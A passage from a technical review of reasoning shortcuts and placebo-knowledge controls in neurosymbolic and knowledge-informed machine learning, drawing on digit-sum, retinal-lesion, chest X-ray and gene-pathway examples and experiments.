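One of these is the correct assignment, and the rest are shortcuts. This covers only assignments that always map a given g to the same combination, and it assumes that the image determines the concepts and the concepts determine the label. The rule sets β, the training examples determine which g the condition must hold for, and the architecture limits which α the network can learn. Extra loss terms can exclude some of the α that fit the labels.

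With the referral rule and all four combinations in the training data, the network has to report "no lesion" for healthy eyes, but it can report each of the other three combinations as any of those three. There are therefore 3³ = 27 possible assignments, of which 26 are shortcuts. If any of five findings leads to referral, 31 combinations do so, and the number of assignments is 31³¹, which has 47 digits. The count measures how ambiguous the task is, not how likely the network is to learn a shortcut, since some assignments are much harder to learn than others. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces the shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, like the one between haemorrhage and exudate.

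### More rules and more tasks

Breaking the symmetry with another rule requires an expert to find one, and for digit sums there is none to add because the rule of addition is already complete. A network can instead learn several tasks that share the same concepts. If the labels in the digit example also record whether the left digit is larger than the right one, the number of assignments that fit falls from 60 to 15.

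Labels for the sum and the product leave four possible assignments. Marconato and colleagues state in their overview that only the correct assignment remains in this case, but swapping 4 and 5 changes neither their sum nor their product, and the same is true of 2 and 3. All three labels together leave only the correct assignment.

Marconato and colleagues tested this remedy in 2023 on three pairs of digits, with DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks. Networks trained on sums alone had an F1 score of zero for the digits, although one scored 99.5% for the sums. Training on products alone gave digit scores of 38% to 78%, and training on both tasks gave 98% to 99.8%. In the retinal case, severity grades could serve as a further task, since the definition of grade 3 mentions haemorrhages and not exudates. But a clinic would need labels for the grades, and these would help only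 if the two lesions did not always occur together.

Ontology rules can also help a model choose between concepts that fit the labels equally well. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Song and Hoehndorf, 2026) presents a method that makes concept combinations less probable if they violate a rule, without forbidding them. On digit sums, F1 for the digits rose from 0.22 to 0.50, but nearly all of the gain came from one rule about which digit stood on the left; without it, F1 was 0.26. The researchers had built this order into the data, so the rule supplied the information that the sums left out. On real driving scenes, traffic rules raised F1 for six concepts only slightly, from 0.33 to 0.36.

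Most facts in a medical ontology would do little to correct a network that has swapped haemorrhages and exudates. For example, the fact that a retinal haemorrhage is a retinal finding can't distinguish the two, because an exudate is also a retinal finding. A rule that haemorrhages are red and exudates yellowish would help more, provided that a program measured the colour directly instead of leaving it to the network as another unlabelled concept.

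*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) points out that a model can also satisfy an if-then rule, "P implies Q", by never predicting P. For the rule "pneumonia implies lung opacity", pneumonia labels would prevent this, but the network could still satisfy the rule by copying its pneumonia output into the opacity output.

### Missing combinations in the training data

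In one experiment, Marconato and colleagues used 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight with only even digits and eight with only odd ones. All the networks processed the two images separately. With all three methods, F1 was 85% to 99% for the sums but below 0.5% for the digits.

These scores are for concepts, whereas the robustness claim is about accuracy on new data. Song and Hoehndorf used a smaller task that relates the two. During training, the network sees the digits 0 to 4, but only the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. The other 18 ordered pairs serve as shifted data. All the methods they compared reached 100% accuracy on the training sums, but their digit F1 scores ranged from 0.27 to 0.40. Even a network trained on the true digits reached only 0.70.

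Their main results do not include accuracy on the 18 unseen pairs, but simple arithmetic shows how bad it can get. If the same network reads both images, exactly two wrong assignments fit the training sums:

| Digit in the image | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Shortcut B | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Both get all the training sums right but only one of the 18 unseen pairs, 1 + 1. The rule of addition is true for every pair and the images look the same as before, so only the combinations are new.

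A hospital can partly protect itself by collecting rarer combinations, such as patients with exudates alone. But it has to know which combinations are missing, and referral labels don't record this.

### Networks that read one object at a time

Complete data are not always enough either. Marconato and colleagues trained networks on all pairs of digits, and on a parity task where the label states whether the number of ones among three bits is odd. They kept 30 runs per method that fitted the labels almost perfectly and counted how many had learned a shortcut:

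| Task | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, all bits read together | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Digit sums, both digits read together | 96.7% | 82.9% | 100% |
| Either task, each input read separately | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A network that classifies two digits jointly can swap their left and right labels without changing the sum. Applying the same classifier to each digit separately prevents this swap. If the training set contains all pairs, 0 + 0 = 0 forces the classifier to label 0 as 0, 1 + 1 = 2 forces it to label 1 as 1, and so on up to 9.

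This remedy takes little effort when the input consists of separate objects, but a retinal photograph shows all the lesions at once. A program could cut out each lesion first, but this requires a detector and introduces the detector's errors. Even then, a network that classifies the cut-outs could swap the names "haemorrhage" and "exudate", because the referral rule doesn't distinguish them.

### Reconstruction and concept labels

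A reconstruction term in the loss requires the network to redraw the image from its concepts and some extra numbers for style. This discourages it from giving two different digits the same label. In the first digit example, 36 of the 60 assignments keep all four digits distinct. One of these is correct, so 35 shortcuts would survive, including the one in the table. The reconstruction term wouldn't expose the swapped lesions either. A lesion of a few pixels also adds very little to the total error of a redrawn photograph.

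Concept labels are the most direct reply, and Marconato and colleagues tried them alone and in combination on the 16 pairs of even or odd digits. They also tried an entropy term, which encourages the network to use all the digits equally often. The table gives F1 for the digits:

| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
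| Reconstruction | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Entropy term | 0.1% | 0.1% | 53.9% |
| Concept labels | 0.1% | 21.5% | 0.2% |
| Concept labels and entropy term | 88.0% | 41.5% | 98.6% |
| All three | 96.2% | 47.2% | 98.5% |

The scores for concept labels alone are so low that the labels can hardly have covered every digit. No single addition solved the problem for any of the three methods, and the combination that worked for two of them failed for the third, the semantic loss.

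The result was less extreme for driving scenes, where DeepProbLog used 21 concepts, such as "road clear", to choose among four actions. Without concept labels, F1 was 71.4% for the actions and 39.4% for the concepts. Adding concept labels raised F1 for the concepts to 60.5% but lowered it for the actions to 68.2%. Some of the remaining errors came from the labels, because annotators had often marked the concepts needed for "turn left" as absent. Medical labels can be unreliable too. In Fytas and colleagues' study, the two radiologists who labelled atelectasis from images agreed little better than chance.

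Labelling also takes a lot of work. In the worst case, according to the overview, researchers would have to annotate every combination of concepts, because a flexible network can fit the annotated ones and misread the rest. Prototypes need far fewer labels. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) train a network to take into account how similar an image is to a handful of labelled examples. One labelled image of each digit can be enough to identify which digit is which, according to *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026). Andolfi and Giunchiglia also report much better concepts on driving scenes, though the overview lists prototypes as failing to prevent all shortcuts there. The method relies on images of the same concept forming a cluster in the network's representation, but a faint early opacity may not be close to a dense one.

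Many concept bottlenecks also learn the step from findings to diagnosis, which allows additional shortcuts. For instance, a bottleneck could output "no haemorrhage" under the name "haemorrhage" and give it a negative weight. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) studies models that learn this step. Even when their concepts are accurate, the learned rule can still be wrong, so concept labels are a weaker safeguard in these models than in models with a fixed rule.

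### Ensembles that expose the ambiguity

If a shortcut can't be removed, the model can at least be uncertain about the concepts it affects. Suppose a photograph shows one lesion and the training data don't determine whether the model should call it a haemorrhage or an exudate. A model with the right uncertainty would give "haemorrhage only" and "exudate only" a probability of 50% each and still be certain that the patient should be referred.

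A network that predicts each finding independently cannot do this. If it gives both findings a probability of 0.5, its probability of referral is only 0.75. Training therefore pushes it towards one confident answer, as the semantic loss does, and that answer may be wrong. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (2025) avoids the problem by using a single model that fills in the concepts step by step, so that each can depend on those already filled in.

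The BEARS method, which Emanuele Marconato and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains several networks to predict the correct labels and rewards them for using different concepts to do so. Averaging their outputs leaves high confidence only where the networks agree. In Song and Hoehndorf's test on driving scenes, using three networks instead of one reduced the calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0.33 to 0.18. Concept predictions did not improve (F1 was 0.29, against 0.33 for the single network), and the ensemble had three times as many parameters. The method's main practical use may be to show experts which concepts to label, namely those on which the networks disagree.

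In *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2026) express the uncertainty as a list of possible answers. On the task with 16 pairs of even or odd digits, an earlier method that aimed to include the true pair 90% of the time had to list all 100 pairs. Bortolotti and colleagues removed the pairs that contradicted the likely sums, which left 12 on average. Their guarantee requires a labelled calibration set that resembles the future data, so it does not carry over to a new hospital.

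### Evidence from medical images

Nearly all of these experiments use digits, simple logic puzzles or driving scenes. A limited search of preprints found no study that trained a diagnostic network on diagnoses alone, checked the network's findings for shortcuts and then tested it at another hospital. How often shortcuts occur in medical networks, and how much they reduce accuracy, is therefore unknown.

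The closest test is also by Bortolotti and colleagues, who used chest X-rays with four findings. The label was the number of findings present rather than a diagnosis. This rule is ambiguous because it treats all the findings alike. DeepProbLog got the number right for 72% of the X-rays but all four findings right for only 47%, so for about a quarter of the X-rays, wrong findings added up to the right number. The network had been trained with labels for the findings, so these may be ordinary recognition errors that happen to cancel out. The test also involved no change of hospital.

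Among the medical systems described earlier, the objection applies less to KnoBo and KG-DG than to LWM, the retinal network with 14 visual patterns. KnoBo learns its concepts from radiology reports and KG-DG's detector learns from marked lesions, so both learn what a finding means from something other than the diagnosis. LWM learns its patterns without lesion labels, so a scanner artefact that was common in images of diseased eyes and absent from images of healthy ones would also satisfy its clinical constraint.

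Researchers could test such a model by having an expert mark the findings on only a few hundred images and comparing them with the model's. Without an expert, they could train several copies of the model and compare their concepts. Disagreement between the copies would reveal a problem, but they might also agree because they had all learned to recognise the same scanner instead of the finding.

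## Testing whether the medical content causes the gain

A method that adds medical knowledge to a network can improve accuracy for reasons other than the medical content. Most papers compare a model that has the ontology or rule with one that lacks it, which measures the combined effect of the medical content and everything else added with it. A stricter test gives another model placebo knowledge, meaning random, shuffled or false knowledge in the same format, and checks whether that model does just as well.

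### What else comes with the knowledge

KG-DG's lesion detector learned from about 500 images with marked lesions, while its competitors had only grades. Other methods add parameters, pretraining or restrictions on the network. Any of these can raise accuracy without medical content, and each needs its own control:

| What comes with the knowledge | Control |
|---|---|
| Links or restrictions | The same number of links or restrictions, placed at random |
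| Extra parameters | An ordinary network of the same size |
| Expert annotations | The same amount of expert time spent on ordinary labels |
| Pretraining | The same pretraining for the competitor |

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* creates a baseline of equal size by taking a concept bottleneck with 500 extra neurons and setting the weight of the concept loss to zero. The baseline keeps all the neurons but never learns the concepts. Matching the annotation effort is harder. If an expert can grade ten photographs in the time it takes to mark the lesions on one, a fair baseline for KG-DG would get 5,000 more graded photographs.

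With a placebo, the gain splits into two parts:

real − none = (placebo − none) + (real − placebo).

Only the last difference can come from the medical content. Even that reading needs care, because false knowledge can do harm.

### Random ancestors and random links

Choi and colleagues included such a control for GRAM in 2016. They gave each code five ancestors drawn at random from the same hierarchy and kept the number of parameters similar. The first two rows show the share of true diagnoses among the top 20 guesses, and the last two show AUROC:

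| Test | No ontology | Random ancestors | Real ancestors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III, second-rarest fifth of diagnoses | 7.3% | 7.1% | 10.2% |
| MIMIC-III, most common fifth | 62.4% | 44.9% | 63.6% |
| Heart failure, 10% of training patients | 0.781 | 0.764 | 0.798 |
| Heart failure, all training patients | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.845 |

GRAM with the real hierarchy performs best in every row, and its architecture does not help without that hierarchy. But random ancestors can make the model much worse than an ordinary network. For the most common diagnoses, GRAM beats the version with random ancestors by 19 points but the ordinary network by only one, so comparing it only with the random version would greatly exaggerate the ontology's value.

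GRAM's best result for the second-rarest fifth, 17.9%, also used starting vectors fitted to the hierarchy, and Choi and colleagues did not test such vectors with random ancestors. The ordinary network reached only 8.4% with starting vectors fitted without the hierarchy, which suggests that the hierarchy matters for this group too. A fairer control would keep the whole tree and shuffle the codes among its lowest positions, so that every code still shared its ancestors with sibling codes.

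Lin, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *KAT-GNN*, ran a similar test with SNOMED CT. They predicted coronary artery disease in 53,567 patients from the Chang Gung hospitals in Taiwan, using one graph of diagnoses and another of laboratory results. They linked the closest 3% of diagnosis pairs and 5% of laboratory pairs, or equal numbers of random pairs. The figures are averages over 30 runs:

| Graph and measure | No added links | Random links | SNOMED CT links |
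|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses, AUROC | 0.756 | 0.759 | 0.765 |
| Diagnoses, AUPRC | 0.307 | 0.320 | 0.324 |
| Laboratory results, AUROC | 0.923 | 0.923 | 0.924 |
| Laboratory results, AUPRC | 0.671 | 0.655 | 0.665 |

For diagnoses, the medical content accounts for about two thirds of the gain in AUROC but only a quarter of the gain in AUPRC. For laboratory results, the model's AUPRC is higher with SNOMED CT links than with random links, but highest with no links. The comparison favours SNOMED CT because Lin and colleagues chose 3% and 5% as the best of six amounts of SNOMED CT links and tested random links only at those amounts.

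The ontology is not the main reason KAT-GNN beats its competitors. The laboratory graph without any SNOMED CT links already reached an AUROC of 0.923, against 0.889 for the best competitor.

The distance formula is also puzzling. As printed, it defines the distance between two concepts as the depth of their lowest shared ancestor, and small values count as close. If depth is measured from the top of the hierarchy, as it usually is, this rule would link the least related pairs. Presumably the program calculates distance differently.

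### Random gene pathways

The largest placebo test comes from molecular biology. In a pathway-informed network, each neuron in one layer represents a biological pathway (a group of genes that work together) and receives input only from those genes. Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (*Sparsity is All You Need*, 2025) took 15 published models of this type and replaced the pathways with random groups of genes, keeping the number of connections the same. They ran each version 20 times.

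Real pathways were not significantly better than random groups in any of the 15 models, and in three models the random groups were significantly better. For five models, Caranzano and colleagues also drew 30 further sets of random groups, to check that the first set had not performed well by chance. The random versions highlighted much the same disease genes. In one cancer model, 21 of the 100 highest-ranked features were known to be related to tumours when the model used real pathways, compared with 20 when it used random groups.

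A study of inflammatory bowel disease, *Large sample size and nonlinear sparse models outline epistatic effects*, also found that pathways from the KEGG database did no better than random connections. The usual comparison, with an ordinary neural network, would not reveal this. *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration*, a review of biologically informed networks, counts 54 papers that compared their model with an ordinary neural network but only 22 that compared it with another biologically informed network.

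*Interpretable Perturbation Modeling Through Biomedical Knowledge Graphs* (2025) found the opposite in a graph network that predicts how drugs change gene activity. The correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.708 with the real graph and 0.537 with shuffled links. Networks without a graph did better than the one with shuffled links.

The architecture may explain the difference. False links in a graph network add irrelevant information to every node's vector, whereas random groups in a pathway network still pass on the activity of their genes, which later layers can combine in useful ways. If so, a placebo that does as well as the real knowledge shows that the restriction was enough to produce the gain, as it may have been in Aaronson and colleagues' census experiment.

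### Random concepts

Concept bottlenecks are particularly easy to fool. Suppose an image network describes each X-ray by two numbers, a and b, and a bottleneck replaces them with two meaningless "concepts":

c₁ = a + 2b and c₂ = 3a − b.

The last layer can recover both numbers, since a = (c₁ + 2c₂)/7 and b = (3c₁ − c₂)/7, and then diagnose as if there were no bottleneck. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues prove the general case in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026). If the features of all images vary in only m independent directions, m random concepts are enough for exact recovery, even when the network has many more than m features.

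In experiments on everyday photographs, bottlenecks with meaningful concepts were only marginally more accurate than those with the same number of random ones. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) reports that 64 random concepts gave 90% accuracy on photographs of ten kinds of object. High accuracy with random concepts is a sign of leakage, which means that the bottleneck passes on information unrelated to the concepts' meaning. The paper's own design arranges the concepts in a hierarchy to limit leakage, and its accuracy with 64 random concepts was lower, at 75%.

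Concept names can also be meaningless. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) replaced the concepts of a bird classifier with phrases such as "bird pizza". The classifier could still name the species from one or two of them, because each species had its own list of concepts and the labelling program looked for those concepts only in images of that species. The same would happen if a program searched for ground-glass opacity only in X-rays labelled "pneumonia".

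These results cover only ordinary accuracy, and a placebo that matches real knowledge on that measure can still fail in other settings. In the two-hospital example, random concepts would let the model use the scanner tag, so the placebo would look better than the true lesion at hospital A but fail at hospital B.

Two studies from earlier sections compared medical content with random content on images from another source. Pang and colleagues used random importance ranks, and the BoMD team used random vectors for the disease names. Medical content performed better in both studies, although the gains were small and neither study used a formal ontology. KnoBo has the strongest results under domain shift, but it has not yet been tested against random concepts.

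### Shuffled facts and question answering

Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, asked a different question, namely whether a trained model uses the facts in its graph. They worked outside medicine, with questions about common sense. They trained each model with the real graph, froze it, and then damaged every fact. The table shows the accuracy of one of their two models on two sets of questions:

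| Graph at test time | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| None (separate model without a graph) | 62.0% | 53.4% |
| Original | 68.0% | 57.2% |
| Every relation replaced by an implausible one | 67.6% | 52.2% |
| All but ten facts deleted | 67.6% | 51.0% |
| Output of the graph part set to zero | 66.4% | 54.0% |

On OpenBookQA, the model keeps nearly all of its gain when only ten facts are left in the graph, and almost three quarters of it when the graph part of the model is switched off. Most of the gain must therefore come from how training with a graph changed the rest of the model. On CommonsenseQA, the gain disappears when the facts are removed, perhaps because the questions were written from the same graph. Even there, an algorithm that searched for ways to corrupt the graph without hurting performance found false relations that preserved about half of the gain.

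The experiment does not show how a model would perform if it were trained on a false graph from the start. But it requires no retraining, so developers of medical systems could run it in an afternoon.

*HypoKG* (2026) tested language models that proposed hypotheses from chains of facts in biomedical graphs. The control kept the two ends of each chain but shuffled the steps between them. The score for how well the claims matched the evidence fell from 2.81 to 2.01, and it fell by 1.11 for the large model Qwen3-235B. For BioMistral-7B, a small model, the score barely changed in one of the two conditions, which suggests that it made little use of the steps even when they were intact. Some of the drop may be due to misleading steps rather than the loss of correct ones, as with GRAM's random ancestors.

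*Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge* (2026) also used invented facts, and found that a graph's content matters mostly when the models have not already learned it. A graph of made-up names raised accuracy by about 77 points, because no model could have learned those facts in training. A public medical graph changed accuracy by at most 5.5 points in either direction. The exception was new information that a model could not guess. Without the graph, a model named the disease that the new drug pivekimab sunirine treats in only one of 12 attempts.

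### What a single rule is worth

A placebo tests the knowledge as a whole. When a system has several rules, removing one at a time can mislead, because two rules that overlap can each look useless while the other is present. Yang and Ren (2020), in *A Quantitative Perspective on Values of Domain Knowledge for Machine Learning*, use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint profit. Let V(S) be the gain in accuracy from a set S of rules. The value of rule n is its average contribution over all orders in which one could add the N rules:

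φ_n = (1/N) Σ_S [V(S ∪ {n}) − V(S)] / C(N − 1, |S|),

where S runs over all sets without rule n, and C(N − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets with the same size as S.

In their example, a network learns to read digits from 100 labelled images and about 60,000 unlabelled ones. Rule 1 indicates whether each unlabelled image shows a digit between 0 and 3, and rule 2 whether it shows one between 0 and 6. Accuracy is 83.7% with neither rule, 92.2% with rule 1, 96.5% with rule 2 and 97.3% with both.

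Rule 1 adds 8.5 points if it is added first but only 0.8 if it is added after rule 2, so its value is the average, 4.7 points. Rule 2 adds 12.8 points if it is added first and 5.1 after rule 1, so its value is 9.0 points. Apart from rounding, the two values add up to the full gain of 13.6 points. The gains from using each rule alone add up to 21.3 points, and the losses from removing each rule from the pair add up to only 5.9.

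Yang and Ren then made rule 2 wrong for 10% of the unlabelled images. The value of rule 2 fell to 7.5 points, and the value of rule 1 rose to 5.5. Accuracy with both rules dropped by only half a point, because rule 1 partly compensated for the errors in rule 2.

These "rules" are annotations, since someone has to answer yes or no for each image. A fair comparison model would get the same 60,000 answers in some other form. The number of trained models the calculation needs also doubles with each added rule, so ten rules would need 1,024, though sampling some of the orders in which rules are added gives an approximation.

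The values depend on where V comes from. In the two-hospital example, the lesion rule has a value of −5 points when V comes from hospital A and +85 points when it comes from hospital B.

### Missing and false rules

Real medical knowledge always has some errors, and their effect depends on how strictly the model applies it. Song and Hoehndorf multiply the probability of each combination of concepts by

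exp(−β Σ_j λ_j v_j),

where v_j is 0 if the combination obeys rule j and up to 1 if it breaks it, λ_j is the weight of the rule and β sets the overall strength. Take the X-ray from the section on penalties, where "pneumonia without opacity" had a probability of 0.56. With β and λ both at 1, the rule "pneumonia implies lung opacity" lowers this to 0.32 after rescaling. A hard rule lowers it to zero.

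Song and Hoehndorf prove that if errors in the soft rules change the sum in the exponent by at most ε for every combination, the logarithm of each combination's prior probability changes by at most 2βε. With β = 1 and ε = 0.5, the probability changes by a factor of at most about 2.7. A single false hard rule, however, can give a real case, such as a patient whose early pneumonia does not show on the X-ray, a probability of zero, and training then gets no signal to correct it.

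In one of their logic puzzles, about 20% of the training examples break the rule that comes with it. The F1 score for the concepts was 0.78 without the rule, 0.78 with a soft version and 0.52 with a hard one. Label accuracy was more than 99.8% in all three cases, so it didn't reveal the drop in concept F1.

Song and Hoehndorf damaged the soft rules in two ways on digit sums. Random deletion lowered the concept scores gradually. Adding a false rule that favoured a shortcut did more harm, and giving that rule more weight pushed the model further towards the wrong digits. They call this the main failure mode of their method. Their tests used only digits, logic puzzles and driving scenes.

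Sound rules did not make the model robust to new sums either. After training on sums up to 8, the model with soft rules was 1.4% accurate on sums from 9 to 18, compared with 2.9% for a similar method without them. With labels for the digits, accuracy was 25.9%.

Networks can sometimes discard false links during training. In *Biologically informed neural network models are robust to spurious interactions via self-pruning*, Nordenstorm, Baghdassarian and colleagues (2026) added 100 random links to a map of the signals inside cells and trained 50 networks for each setting. When the penalty on large weights was strong enough, training shrank the false links more than the original ones. However, most such networks cannot add a link that is missing from the map.

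As with labels, random errors in concepts do less harm than consistent ones. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that errors in concept labels cancel out during training if they are unrelated to the image features. They flipped a quarter of the concept labels at random in a set of synthetic pictures of coloured shapes, and a bottleneck still recognised 98% of the concepts correctly. With labels from an object detector that made consistent mistakes, it recognised 85%. When they applied the true rule to these concepts, it identified the objects 98% of the time with random errors and 4% of the time with consistent ones, where guessing gives 3%. A trained last layer reached 100% in both cases, which hid the difference.

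Errors and gaps in medical knowledge are rarely random. In 2011, Alan Rector and colleagues described a fault in SNOMED CT's anatomy that placed structures of the foot under the pelvis. Such an error affects every code below it in the same way. Laboratory tests have no standard mapping to SNOMED CT, so Lin and colleagues had to match them by keyword, which they suspect is one reason the links did not raise AUPRC. In the bowel disease study, only a third of the genes were linked to a KEGG pathway. Most of the harm from gaps in Abdullah and colleagues' drug graph occurred in oncology.

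Random deletion therefore probably understates the harm. A more realistic test would be to remove a whole branch of the ontology, such as all cancer drugs, and retrain the model.
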